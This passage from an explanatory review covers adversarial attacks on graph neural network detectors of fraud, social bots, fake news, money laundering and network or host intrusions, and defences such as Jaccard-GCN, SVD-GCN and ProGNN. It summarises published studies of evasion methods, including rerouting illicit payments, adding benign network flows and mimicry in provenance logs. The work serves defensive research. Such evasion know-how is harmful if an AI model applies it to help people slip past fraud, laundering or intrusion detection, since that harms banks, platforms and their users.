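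The attack changed the error rate on nodes outside the gangs by less than 0.1 points in every test, so an owner who monitored only overall accuracy would probably not notice it.

MonTi can place each link separately, which a real gang couldn't do. On Yelp, a new review would automatically be linked to every other review of that product from the same month, so its author couldn't link it to just three of them. To link a new article to an old one, several accounts would have to tweet both. MonTi keeps each feature of a new article within the range found in the graph, but this still allows an article with every feature at its extreme, and there may be no real article like that.

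### The error before the attack

CARE-GNN and PC-GNN missed about half of the gangs' articles on the news graph even before any attack. Choi and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.86 for CARE-GNN and 0.78 for PC-GNN there, compared with 0.93 for the plain GCN and 0.96 for GAGA. The AUC is the probability that a random fraudulent node gets a higher fraud score than a random benign one. A bank would be unlikely to choose either of the weaker models for such data, so GAGA's rise from 21.7 to 41.3 per cent is more relevant, even though it is half as large.

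A miss rate also depends on the threshold above which the detector flags an article as fake. The GCN missed 47 per cent of the gangs' articles despite its good AUC, so it must have ranked many fake articles above most real ones but below its threshold. Lowering the threshold could catch more of them but would also raise more false alarms. The study doesn't measure how much of the attack's effect would survive that change.

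Choi and colleagues also split the news gangs by $B$, the number of members plus direct neighbours:

| Gang plus direct neighbours | CARE-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 48.0% → 58.7% | 16.4% → 28.0% |
| 11 to 1,000 | 51.3% → 83.4% | 11.6% → 28.0% |
| Over 1,000 | 55.0% → 98.7% | 28.7% → 56.1% |

They conclude that large gangs are the greater threat, particularly to detectors that judge neighbours one by one. But larger gangs also had larger budgets. By the formula, a gang in the smallest group could add exactly one article, while one with 1,000 nodes in its neighbourhood could add 50, so the table can't separate the effect of size from the effect of budget. The smallest gangs are in a way the more striking case, since a single new article raised both detectors' misses by more than ten points.

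### Bots that protect one another

Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *My Brother Helps Me*, tested an attack on Twitter bot detectors. The attacker adds only one new account with one link, near the bot to be protected, and leaves existing links unchanged. The new account is also a bot, so it must pass as human too. The attacker trains a surrogate model and relies on the attack transferring to unseen detectors. Against four detectors on two datasets, the attack succeeded more than 73 per cent of the time, and the detectors flagged fewer than 13 per cent of the new accounts.

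An attacker needs an actual profile rather than a list of numbers, so the method converts its result into a description, tweets and account statistics, within limits taken from human users. Those statistics include followers and days of activity, which a new account lacks, so the attack would probably take longer than its single link suggests. According to the survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), small and realistic changes to an account's own metadata can also greatly weaken detection, even when no link changes.

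*ROBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker 200 accounts: 100 automated bots, 50 "cyborgs" run partly by people, and 50 new accounts that a generative model created by slightly altering existing profiles. The attacker can only add links from these accounts, and it uses reinforcement learning to choose the links by trial and error on a GCN surrogate. The table shows the accuracy of three detectors before and after the attack. The third column gives the share of labelled accounts in the more common class, which is roughly the accuracy of a detector that puts every account in that class.

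| | Links added | Same answer for all | GCN | Graph attention network | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 15% | 63% | 91.8 → 63.2 | 92.0 → 48.2 | 95.1 → 56.6 |
| MGTAB | 0.35% | 73% | 78.5 → 76.1 | 73.0 → 72.2 | 85.7 → 83.4 |
| TwiBot-20 | 4% | 56% | 79.1 → 71.9 | 85.5 → 54.1 | 85.4 → 84.0 |
| MGTAB-Large | 4% | 73% | 83.3 → 70.8 | 83.4 → 72.2 | 86.5 → 84.6 |

On Cresci-15, where accounts have few links, the detectors became useless or worse. Yang, Zeng and colleagues attribute the small losses on MGTAB to its density, since 1.7 million real links surround the false ones. This fits the formula for the average, but the attention network was already no better than guessing on MGTAB, so its score could hardly fall further. In another of their experiments, six detectors lost about 16 points on average on both graphs after 1,000 steps of attack training. Density may therefore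 protect a detector less than the table suggests.

The performance of GraphSAGE, a GNN that averages over a random sample of neighbours, barely changed on the two large graphs. Yang, Zeng and colleagues think the sampling left out most of the false links. Sampling didn't help on Cresci-15, which had few genuine links to sample instead. Their study doesn't test any defence.

### Sharing real news to protect a false story

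Fake-news detectors often use a graph of users and posts, in which a link means that the user shared the post. Wang, Dou and colleagues attacked such detectors in two ways. In a direct attack, an account with a history of sharing reliable news shares the fake post. In an indirect attack, an account that has already shared the fake post then shares reliable news. Like an influencer attack, the indirect attack leaves the fake post's own links unchanged but makes one of its neighbours look more respectable.

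The attacker controls three kinds of account. Bots are cheap but have little history, paid crowd workers are expensive but have credible profiles, and cyborgs fall in between. The attacker knows the type of GNN but not its weights, and again uses reinforcement learning to search for an attack. On posts checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the indirect attack made a GCN misclassify 92 per cent of the fake posts it targeted, a graph attention network 33 per cent and GraphSAGE 28 per cent. Adding shares at random made them misclassify 45, 14 and 13 per cent, respectively. On a larger graph of celebrity news, the attack misled the GCN on 64 per cent of targets, the graph attention network on 21 per cent and GraphSAGE on 36 per cent.

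The more widely a post had spread, the harder it was to disguise. In tests that used only crowd workers, the attack misled the GCN on 30 per cent of PolitiFact posts with fewer than 10 shares and on 6 per cent of those with more than 100. This matches the plain-average example, where having 20 fraudulent neighbours made a target harder to disguise. A false story would be easiest to disguise in its first hours, when catching it matters most.

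Direct attacks worked better than indirect ones on the attention network and worse on the other two models. Zhu and colleagues had proved that direct changes always do more harm, but only for a simplified network on a homophilous graph with one kind of node. In the sharing graph, a post's neighbours are users, so the result need not hold there. Wang, Dou and colleagues recommend that platforms watch accounts with good records as closely as obvious bots, and check what else the users who share a suspicious post do.

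### Rerouting laundered money

An attack on the adjacency matrix doesn't suit payments, because it can't move one payment between two accounts without moving the others. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated bank data in which more than half of the connected pairs of accounts had several payments between them, and those pairs accounted for over 91 per cent of all payments. Detectors for such data keep each payment as a separate link with its own amount and time.

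Heijmans and colleagues therefore use an incidence matrix, with a row for each account and a column for each payment. The column for a payment from account 3 to account 4 has −1 in row 3, +1 in row 4 and zeros elsewhere. The attack changes only the receiver, never the sender, amount or time. During the search, each payment has a probability of being rerouted and a probability for each possible new receiver. For example, this payment might have a 40 per cent chance of being rerouted and, if rerouted, a 75 per cent chance of going to account 5 and a 25 per cent chance of going to account 1. Its column would then have 0.6 in row 4, 0.3 in row 5 and 0.1 in row 1. Projected gradient descent, or PR-BCD on a large graph, adjusts these probabilities and then samples the final changes from them.

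A bank might notice if rerouting changed the overall pattern of payments. Launderers often send money back and forth between two accounts or around a triangle, so the attack can include a penalty for changing the number of such short cycles. If $A$ counts the payments from each account to each other one, the trace of $A^2$ (the sum of its diagonal) divided by 2 gives the number of two-account cycles. The trace of $A^3$ divided by 3 gives the number of triangles. For $n$ accounts, the penalty is

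$$\frac{1}{2n}\left[\left(\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\phi(A)^2 - \operatorname{Tr}\phi(A')^2}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\phi(A)^3 - \operatorname{Tr}\phi(A')^3}{3}\right)^2\right]$$

where $A'$ is the changed graph and $\phi$ compresses large counts so that parallel payments count roughly once. The penalty stops at triangles because longer walks can return to the same account on the way, and the trace would count them as cycles. Like Nettack's degree test, it looks only at totals for the whole graph. The attack could break one triangle and create another elsewhere without any cost.

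Heijmans and colleagues first tested the attack on artificial graphs of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. The detector had to recognise 11 patterns associated with laundering, such as cycles and accounts that collect money from many others. They measured its performance by PR-AUC, the share of flagged cases that are correct, averaged over all levels of strictness. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent. When the attack rerouted 10 per cent of the payments, PR-AUC fell from 99 to 80 per cent. Adding a mild penalty for changing the cycle counts made the attack much harder to spot in those counts and reduced its effect by less than one point.

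The damage varied by pattern. Detection of cycles through five or six accounts fell from nearly perfect to below 60 per cent, while detection of patterns with many parallel routes fell much less. One changed receiver is enough to break a long cycle. Some of this loss may not be a real failure, because detectors are scored against the original labels. If rerouting has broken an account's only cycle, a detector that no longer reports a cycle there is right about the new graph but is still marked wrong.

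Adversarial training, in which the model trains on graphs that an attack has changed, recovered some of the loss. Under the same 10 per cent attack, the adversarially trained models kept a PR-AUC of about 88 per cent, against 80 for the undefended model, and they still scored close to 99 per cent on the clean graph. Training against an attack on only 0.5 per cent of payments gave nearly all of the benefit. The gain was slightly larger when Heijmans and colleagues removed the cycle penalty from both training and testing, so it did not depend on the penalty.

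The next tests used IBM's simulated bank data. The smallest dataset has over 5 million payments, about one in a thousand of them illicit. The detector classifies payments, and the attacker may reroute only illicit ones, and only to accounts that also take part in laundering, so the labels stay correct. These tests didn't use the cycle penalty.

Rerouting up to 5 per cent of the illicit payments reduced PR-AUC by less than 5 per cent of its original value. When 50 per cent were rerouted, about 800 payments in one of the datasets, the loss reached 20 per cent. Random rerouting under the same rules reduced PR-AUC much less, so the choice of payments and receivers mattered. The loss also depended on the detector and the dataset. A model that combines several kinds of average lost about 3 per cent of its PR-AUC on the dataset with more laundering, but about 24 per cent on the one with less.

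Adversarial training worked better in this setting. When 50 per cent of the illicit payments were attacked, the score of a model trained against attacks on 20 per cent fell no more than the undefended model's score did under random rerouting. Adversarial training changed the score on clean data by at most 1.3 points.

Heijmans and colleagues also let the attacker reroute any payment to any account, and the results depended heavily on that assumption. Rerouting 10 per cent of all payments cut PR-AUC by 39 to 70 per cent, but random rerouting alone cut it by 19 to 64 per cent, so most of the damage came from scrambling the ledger, which no launderer can do. Defending against this attacker also had bigger drawbacks. Adversarial training lowered the score on clean data by 2.0 to 6.5 points, and on two of the four datasets the trained model did worse than the undefended one when the attack was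 small.

### What the simulations show about real criminals

The attackers in these studies are simulated, and they all know more than most criminals would. The attacker in the laundering study knows the detector's weights, the whole payment graph and every illicit payment. It also controls all the laundering accounts in the dataset as if they belonged to one organisation, although real launderers may compete or not know of one another. Heijmans and colleagues present this as a worst case. Attacks on social networks require weaker assumptions, because anyone can see many of the links and an attacker can collect much of the graph before choosing whom to follow.

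The attackers in these studies also lose almost nothing when they guess wrong. A program can try thousands of links against a surrogate, while a fraudster who guesses wrong may lose the account. Wang, Dou and colleagues give bots, cyborgs and crowd workers different budgets to reflect their costs, but none of the studies compares the cost of an attack with the money it would protect. A launderer who already escapes detection most of the time might not find it worthwhile to reroute half of all illicit payments.

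The simulations may make detectors look too strong in other ways. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TransXion*, note that banks can rarely share real payment data and that much laundering remains undiscovered, so researchers test on simulated data in which the laundering follows a fixed set of templates. A detector can score well by learning the templates. To test this, they had a program disguise the laundering in AMLWorld, a simulated dataset from the same IBM generator that Heijmans and colleagues used. The program could add intermediaries, merge accounts, split flows among several recipients and adjust amounts or times. A monitoring model scored each attempt, and the program learned to lower the score.

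A GNN for parallel payments had an average precision (a measure very similar to PR-AUC) of 0.64 on the original data and 0.51 on the disguised data. Its score fell further, to 0.43, when the monitor was a tree-based model that uses payment data but not the graph. An attacker may therefore be able to find a disguise that works against a graph model without having one, let alone the bank's own. The launderers are still simulated, but they start from the behaviour a launderer can control, and the result suggests that scores on template data are too optimistic.

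Direct evidence about what criminals know is scarce. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) tested real bank data for smurfing, which means splitting a large sum into payments just below the amount that triggers an alert. Launderers who knew the bank's thresholds would have a reason to do this, which would leave an unusual number of payments just under them. The study found no such excess, and so no sign that the thresholds had leaked. If the launderers in those data didn't know the thresholds, they are unlikely to have known the weights of a neural network. But in simulations the test could detect smurfing only when it made up at least 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of transactions. Illicit payments of every kind make up about 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of IBM's simulated data, so the test could have missed smurfing on that scale.

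## Can added traffic or activity hide an intrusion?

A launderer changes a payment graph by moving money, which has a cost. An intruder who already controls a computer in a company's network can change the security team's graph at almost no cost, because each extra connection from that computer adds a link. Some detectors monitor traffic between computers, while others monitor activity inside one computer. They build their graphs from different logs, and added links affect them differently.

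### How traffic becomes a graph

Many networks summarise each communication as a flow record, which lists the two endpoints, the duration, and the numbers of packets and bytes. In a flow graph, each endpoint is a node and each flow is a link with these numbers attached. An endpoint is often a computer's address combined with a port, a number that distinguishes connections on one machine, so a busy computer can appear as thousands of nodes.

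The detector has to classify flows, which are links in this graph, but most GNNs classify nodes. A line graph solves this by turning each flow into a node and linking two flows if they share an endpoint. The line graph can become very large. An endpoint with 100 flows has 100 links in the original graph but produces 4,950 in the line graph, one for each pair of flows.

E-GraphSAGE, a widely used detector, works directly on the flow graph and represents each flow by joining the representations of its two endpoints, which summarise the flows around them. This helps it detect attacks such as network scans, in which one machine contacts many others to look for weaknesses. Each flow may look harmless, but together they form a conspicuous pattern of links from one machine to many others.

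### What an intruder can change

*Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) works out which graph changes are feasible for an intruder who controls at least one computer. The paper assumes the intruder knows some of the network's other endpoints and suspects that a GNN monitors the network, but does not know the GNN's weights or settings.

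An intruder can easily add a link, since a single packet is enough to create a flow record. Deleting one would require access to the device that exports the records or the software that builds the graph, which are usually among the best-protected parts of a network. An intruder can avoid creating a link by not sending the traffic, but a scan has to contact other machines to find anything.

The intrusion must also still work. Adding flows makes this easy because it leaves the malicious flows unchanged, whereas delaying or padding them could interfere with the intrusion. The new traffic has to look plausible to an analyst and get past the network's ordinary filters. For example, an intruder would have to forge an address to add a link from a computer they do not control. Many networks block packets with forged addresses, so Venturi and colleagues left this attack out of their tests.

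New nodes are harder to prevent because the intruder can add one to the graph by contacting an outside computer or an unused port. A detector that ignored all outside endpoints would miss intrusions that come from outside.

### Changing the records and changing the graph

Venturi and colleagues used two datasets to test E-GraphSAGE and LineGraphSAGE, a similar model that works on line graphs. CTU-13 contains traffic from several botnets (groups of infected computers under remote control) in a medium-sized network. ToN-IoT covers attacks such as scanning, password cracking and ransomware on networks of internet-connected devices. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each type of attack, with ten benign flows for every malicious one. Without manipulation, E-GraphSAGE caught on average 93 per cent of the malicious flows on CTU-13 and 97 per cent on ToN-IoT. LineGraphSAGE caught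 92 and 98 per cent.

They first left the graph unchanged and altered the malicious flows' records, adding up to 1,024 units to the duration, bytes sent or received, packet count, or combinations of these. After the largest changes, a random forest, a standard classifier that judges each flow separately, caught only about 10 per cent of the malicious flows on CTU-13. The performance of both GNNs fell very little on CTU-13 and not at all on ToN-IoT.

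The researchers then left the malicious flows unchanged and added benign flows from each compromised endpoint to random destinations. With just one added flow per endpoint, E-GraphSAGE missed most of the botnet traffic in CTU-13. LineGraphSAGE tolerated more added flows, but its detection rate fell below 50 per cent in most cases once each endpoint had more than five. On ToN-IoT, E-GraphSAGE's performance also declined early for most attack types, and LineGraphSAGE again did better.

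A likely reason for the difference is that in a line graph each flow is a node and keeps its own record, as the target account did in the plain-average example. E-GraphSAGE mixes a flow's record with those of the other flows at its endpoints before passing it to the classifier.

In their smallest attack, Venturi and colleagues added one flow per compromised endpoint, which was still a large addition. They counted every address and port as a separate node and treated all the ports of an infected computer as compromised. The test data for the Neris botnet therefore had 13,755 compromised endpoints, so this attack added 13,755 flows to a set with 20,284 malicious ones.

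The attack may also have worked so well because the five botnets had only one or two malicious flows per compromised endpoint. If a malicious flow counts as +1 and a benign one as −1, adding one benign flow to an endpoint with one malicious flow moves its average from 1 to 0.

Even adding 20 flows per endpoint did not affect the classifier for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with traffic. Venturi and colleagues suggest this was because the data contained only 202 compromised endpoints, which limited the attacker's influence. But those endpoints also had about 23 malicious flows each, on average, and adding 20 benign flows to 23 malicious ones still leaves a slightly positive average.

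### When more links make detection easier

In another test, the compromised endpoints sent extra malicious flows to random destinations, linking them to computers that otherwise had only benign traffic. E-GraphSAGE's detection rate fell more slowly than when benign flows were added, but it still approached zero for most attack types at the highest levels of added traffic.

For two of the botnets and three of the ToN-IoT attacks, however, the detection rate fell and then rose again as more flows were added. Venturi and colleagues conclude that the extra malicious flows eventually formed a pattern that the classifier detected. An intruder who can't query the detector can't know how many added flows will make the detection rate start rising again.

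The added malicious flows could also make the detector flag innocent computers, overwhelming the security team with false alarms. Venturi and colleagues describe this possibility, but they measured only the share of malicious flows the detector caught.

Adding new endpoints did much less damage. One new node had no visible effect on E-GraphSAGE, and large losses appeared only with 100 or more new nodes that each received at least five flows. LineGraphSAGE resisted even most of the largest attacks. However, 100 new nodes with five flows each add only 500 flows, while the smallest attack on the Neris data added 13,755, so the comparison doesn't show that a flow to a new endpoint is less harmful than a flow to an existing one.

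### Choosing the added flows

The destinations in these tests were random, so a careful attacker might do better. *GIANT* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that random changes oversimplify the attacker and that other studies assume privileged access or a view of the complete graph. Its attack also only adds flows, but it searches for effective ones. It arranges the traffic in a hypothetical line graph, chooses the endpoints of each new flow, and adjusts the flow's features to do as much damage as possible without standing out.

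An attacker using GIANT does not need to know how the real detector builds its graph. Zhao and colleagues report that the attack transferred between detectors on two public datasets, one from internet-connected devices and one from a cloud service. This weakens the possible defence of keeping the graph's design secret.

### Retraining on reassigned traffic

Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, tried to make E-GraphSAGE resistant through adversarial training. They trained the model normally for 100 rounds, then for another 100 rounds added growing numbers of copied benign flows. They kept the traffic numbers in each copy but replaced both endpoints with endpoints from the least connected 1 per cent of the graph.

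Endpoints with few flows, like other low-degree nodes, are the easiest to disguise. From the altered training data, the model presumably learns that a benign flow at such an endpoint is weak evidence about the endpoint's other flows. The method doesn't require examples of real evasion or knowledge of which computers are compromised.

Galli and colleagues reran Venturi and colleagues' tests on newly prepared data from the same two datasets. The table shows the share of malicious flows that E-GraphSAGE caught.

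| | Normal training | With reassigned flows |
|---|---|---|
| CTU-13, no manipulation | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| ToN-IoT, no manipulation | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Menti botnet, no manipulation | 100% | 100% |
| Menti botnet, benign flows added | 2.7% | 92.6% |

The last row averages the results for attacks of five sizes, from one to 20 added flows per endpoint. Because that average is 2.7 per cent, the normally trained detector cannot have caught more than 14 per cent at any size, even with only one extra flow per endpoint. Menti showed the largest improvement. Galli and colleagues also report clear gains for two other botnets, for password cracking and for distributed denial-of-service attacks, but no retrained classifier was perfect under attack.

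Retraining slightly lowered precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Average precision fell from 98.0 to 97.4 per cent on CTU-13 and from 99.5 to 99.3 per cent on ToN-IoT. The worst case was the Virut botnet, where precision fell from 97.9 to 94.7 per cent and false alarms rose from about 130 to roughly 340 among 65,000 benign flows. The test data had ten benign flows for each malicious one, but real networks have far more. At 1,000 to one, the Virut error rates would give about two false alarms for every correct alert before retraining and five or six after.

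The attacks in these tests closely resemble the altered flows used in training. Galli and colleagues warn that adversarial training generally works only against attacks similar to its training examples. They did not test GIANT or any other attack that chooses its flows.

Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi (2025) argue in *REAL-IoT* that artificial changes and tests on a single dataset make GNN detectors look more resilient than they are. *Are We There Yet?* (2025), a replication study of graph-based network detectors, reports difficulty reproducing published results, particularly false-alarm rates and robustness to attacks.

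A simpler detector can avoid some attacks. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) introduces GIDS-Lite, which scores each link from a few hand-designed features and does not pass messages between nodes when it makes predictions. An attack that adds links to cover malicious ones applies directly to three graph-based detectors, but it does not work on GIDS-Lite because there is no message passing for the added links to affect. However, GIDS-Lite is vulnerable to a different attack that shifts its representation of a link's two endpoints.

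### Activity inside one computer

Host detectors work from the operating system's audit log, which records events such as a process opening a file, starting another process or connecting to a network address. They turn the log into a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes, files and network connections. Its links have directions and types, such as "read", "write" or "execute", so an analyst can trace a stolen file back to the process that read it and the download that started that process.

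Here too, the intruder can mainly add links. *MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists the links that can occur in such a graph. A process can read a file, contact a network address or start another process, but a network address can't be linked directly to a file or to another network address. An intruder who controls a process can therefore make it do additional, ordinary things. Research on these detectors generally assumes that the log is protected, so the intruder can't remove events afterwards.

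Recordings of real intrusions are scarce, so most of these detectors learn only from normal activity and flag whatever departs from it. Some summarise all or much of the graph and compare the result with summaries of normal periods. Summarising makes them vulnerable to mimicry, in which an intruder surrounds malicious activity with normal activity.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when more than 1 per cent of events form unusual patterns. An intrusion produces 50 such events on a computer with 1,000 events, a share of 5 per cent. If the intruder also causes 9,000 ordinary events, the share falls to 0.5 per cent, although all 50 unusual events are still in the log. Unlike a false link in a GCN, the added activity doesn't have to be near the malicious process, because the detector calculates the share over all events.

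*Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) showed that common design choices left provenance-graph detectors open to mimicry, a problem already known from older host detectors. StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector were highly vulnerable. The attack does not depend on the detector using a neural network, because added normal activity can dilute any summary based on proportions.

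### Judging each process and event separately

Newer detectors score individual nodes or links, so 9,000 ordinary events elsewhere need not make an unusual one look normal. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, built such a detector, ProvFusion, which gives every node three scores:

- The attribute score measures how much the node's name, file path or command differs from those seen in normal activity.
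- The structure score measures how unusual its pattern of links is, ignoring names.
- The causal score measures how implausible its most suspicious link is, given the two nodes that it joins.

Seven simple rules combine these scores, and ProvFusion flags a node if at least four of them agree.

Added activity can't change the attribute score of an existing node, which uses only the node's own text. The causal score takes the highest value among a node's links, and adding normal links doesn't lower a maximum as it would an average. ProvFusion also merges all events between the same two nodes into one link that lists their types, so repeating an ordinary event adds nothing to the graph. The protection is incomplete because the structure and causal scores use representations that a GNN computes, and these still depend on a node's neighbours.

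Yang and colleagues tested ProvFusion with the attack code from the 2023 study. The row without added links comes from their ordinary test on CADETS E3, a log from a security exercise run by the US defence research agency DARPA. That test contains 68 malicious nodes among about 281,500, and they appear to have run the attack on the same data.

| Links added | Malicious nodes found | False alarms |
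|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 23 | 31 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 34 |

Yang and colleagues write that ProvFusion still found every malicious node it had found before, but by their figures it missed two of them. The larger effect was an increase in false alarms, which cut precision from 96 to 39 per cent. They think the links meant to look normal created small local inconsistencies, which the detector flagged. If so, many of the false alarms would be near the intrusion and might lead an analyst to it. They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which the same kind of mimicry had little effect on detectors that judge single nodes or links.

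*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an entity behaves as its name implies. The detector uses normal logs to learn a typical region of behaviour for each program name, file name and network port. It raises an alert if, for example, a process named after the web server nginx falls outside nginx's region or behaves more like a file-search tool. Added activity helps an intruder only if it suits the name of the process that performs it, and unsuitable activity makes the process more suspicious. Detection on CADETS E3 remained stable under the 2023 attack.

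ProvAgent raised many more false alarms than ProvFusion even without an evasion attack. On CADETS E3, it raised 1,941 while finding 19 malicious nodes. Yan and colleagues use language-model agents to investigate the alerts. Many of the errors involved different programs that make nearly the same system calls, such as one that moves files and one that waits. A malicious program that behaves much like the one it impersonates might go undetected for the same reason.

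The 2023 attack was designed for detectors that summarise whole graphs, so a detector that classifies single nodes can withstand it without being robust in general. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban similarly note that older evasion methods hide malicious nodes among frequent events and largely fail to account for newer detectors that also use the order and meaning of events. Yang and colleagues identify attacking such detectors as the next challenge.

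One intrusion in ProvFusion's own data shows how this might happen. ProvFusion detected 16 of 17 attack campaigns. In the one it missed, a malicious node had ordinary attributes and plausible links, and only its structure looked unusual.

### Adding links at the malicious nodes

Sang and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which the attacker adds links between malicious and benign nodes. They compared their own detector, MirGuard, with three that score single nodes. MirGuard trains on altered versions of normal graphs, and these versions contain only possible links. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of malicious nodes found). The percentages are the number of added links relative to the size of the graph.

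| | F1, no attack | F1, 10% added | F1, 50% added | Precision, 50% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MAGIC | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| FLASH | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| MirGuard | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Judging nodes separately was therefore not enough. But the figures imply that these systems still found most of the malicious nodes. With a precision of 0.31, ThreaTrace could reach an F1 score near 0.49 only by finding practically all of them, and the same is true of MAGIC. (Both F1 scores are slightly higher than the precision allows, so the numbers can't be exact.) FLASH's figures imply that it found about 74 per cent of them, and MirGuard's that it found about 91 per cent.

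Most of the loss for ThreaTrace and MAGIC thus came from false alarms, probably because every added link also gave a benign node a malicious neighbour. A security team could raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more of the intrusion because the attack also worsened the ranking of nodes. MAGIC's AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.745.

The attacks were also very large. The version of CADETS that Sang and colleagues used has about 3.3 million links, so adding 10 per cent would mean about 330,000 new links, compared with at most 5,000 in the test of ProvFusion. Sang and colleagues acknowledge that large changes are hard to make without being noticed.

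The two studies also disagree about which nodes are malicious. Sang and colleagues count 12,846 in CADETS and report a precision of 0.94 for MAGIC without an attack. In Yang and colleagues' test, which had 68 malicious nodes, MAGIC found 22 and raised about 16,500 false alarms. With Sang and colleagues' broader labels, an attack could hide all the nodes an investigator most needs to find and hardly change the score.

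## How do defences recognise or discount false links?

MirGuard relies on rules that hold only for computer logs, such as the rule that a network address can't open a file. A payment or friendship graph has few such rules, because almost any two accounts can be linked. General defences therefore look for statistical signs that a link is false, most commonly that it joins two nodes with little in common.

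### Removing links between dissimilar nodes

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that a lack of shared words can indicate a false link. They experimented on a single paper in Cora-ML that a GCN had classified correctly. After a Nettack attack, a retrained GCN misclassified the paper with a confidence of 0.998. When they let training adjust the weight of every link, the model classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Training had given low weights to most of the links to papers that shared no words with the target. The attack had added all of those links, since every genuine neighbour shared at least one word with the target.

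This led to a simpler defence, Jaccard-GCN, which deletes such links before training and leaves the GCN itself unchanged. It measures the Jaccard similarity of two documents $u$ and $v$:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

Here $M_{11}$ is the number of words that appear in both documents, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the words that appear in only one of them. Suppose one document contains "graph", "attack" and "network", and the other contains "graph", "protein" and "cell". They share one word, and four words appear in only one document, so the similarity is 1/5, or 0.2. Words missing from both don't count. If they did, almost any two papers would look alike, because Cora's vocabulary has 1,433 words and each paper uses only a few of them.

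Wu and colleagues deleted only links with a similarity of zero, so the link between these two documents would stay. A higher threshold would catch more false links but would also delete genuine citations, which often have low similarity. In one attack, for example, Nettack removed a genuine link with a similarity of 0.11 and added two with a similarity of zero.

When Nettack attacked 40 papers in Cora-ML, an undefended GCN classified 2.5 per cent of them correctly, while Jaccard-GCN classified 60 per cent correctly. The defence barely changed accuracy on the clean graph, which was 80.7 per cent with it and 80.9 per cent without it. It checks each link once, which added 7.5 seconds to training even with unoptimised code. But the defence needs node features, so it can't protect a graph like PolBlogs, which has none. An attacker who knows the rule can also get around the defence by linking the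 target to papers that share a word with it.

### Keeping only the broad pattern of links

SVD-GCN doesn't need features. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, use singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each pattern is a table built from two lists of numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is its strength. A large, closely connected group produces a strong pattern. For example, 50 accounts that have all paid one another form a pattern with a strength of 49. SVD-GCN keeps only the ten strongest patterns and trains on their sum.

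A few false links around one node form a weak pattern. Nettack usually makes $d+2$ changes at a target with $d$ links, and the strongest pattern in those changes has a strength of $\sqrt{d+2}$, or about 2.2 for a target with three links. Entezari and colleagues argue that keeping only the ten strongest patterns in the graph removes the attack if this number is smaller than $\sigma_{10}$, the strength of the tenth. They estimate that fewer than 0.4 per cent of the nodes in each of their three graphs had too many links for this to work. The argument is approximate, because a false link into a large group also slightly changes that group's pattern, which the defence keeps.

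On Cora-ML, a GCN classified 82 per cent of 40 target papers correctly before a Nettack attack and 1 per cent after it. SVD-GCN classified 59 per cent correctly after the attack. In these tests, Nettack could change words as well as links, and SVD-GCN simplified the feature table in the same way as the links. An attack designed to hide among the strong patterns lowered SVD-GCN's accuracy to 35 per cent, but it noticeably changed the degree distribution.

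Discarding the weak patterns also discards genuine detail. Accuracy on the targets in the clean graph fell from 82 to 76 per cent on Cora-ML and from 90 to 84 per cent on PolBlogs. The method can also need a lot of computation, because the simplified matrix has a number for almost every pair of nodes. On PubMed, it has about 389 million numbers in place of 44,338 links. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) gives computation on such full matrices as one reason why effective defences are often inefficient.

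### Learning a corrected graph during training

Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN correct the graph before training begins. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, argue that a graph corrected in advance may not suit the classifier. Their method, ProGNN, learns the graph and the classifier together, an approach called graph structure learning. It starts from the observed matrix $A$ and gradually adjusts a new table $S$, whose entries can take any value from 0 to 1, to minimise

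$$\|A - S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat{L}X)$$

The settings $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ determine how much each term counts.

- $\|A - S\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. It keeps the learned graph close to the observed one, since an attacker changes only a small share of the links.
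- $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of all the entries in $S$. It pushes weak links towards zero, because most nodes in real graphs have few links.
- $\|S\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $S$. Like SVD-GCN, it favours a few strong patterns, but it shrinks all of them gradually.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}$ is the classifier's error on the labelled nodes. It favours links that help classification.
- $\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat{L}X)$ adds up, over all links, the squared difference between the features of the two nodes, multiplied by the link's weight. Each node's features are first divided by the square root of its degree. This term makes links between dissimilar nodes costly.

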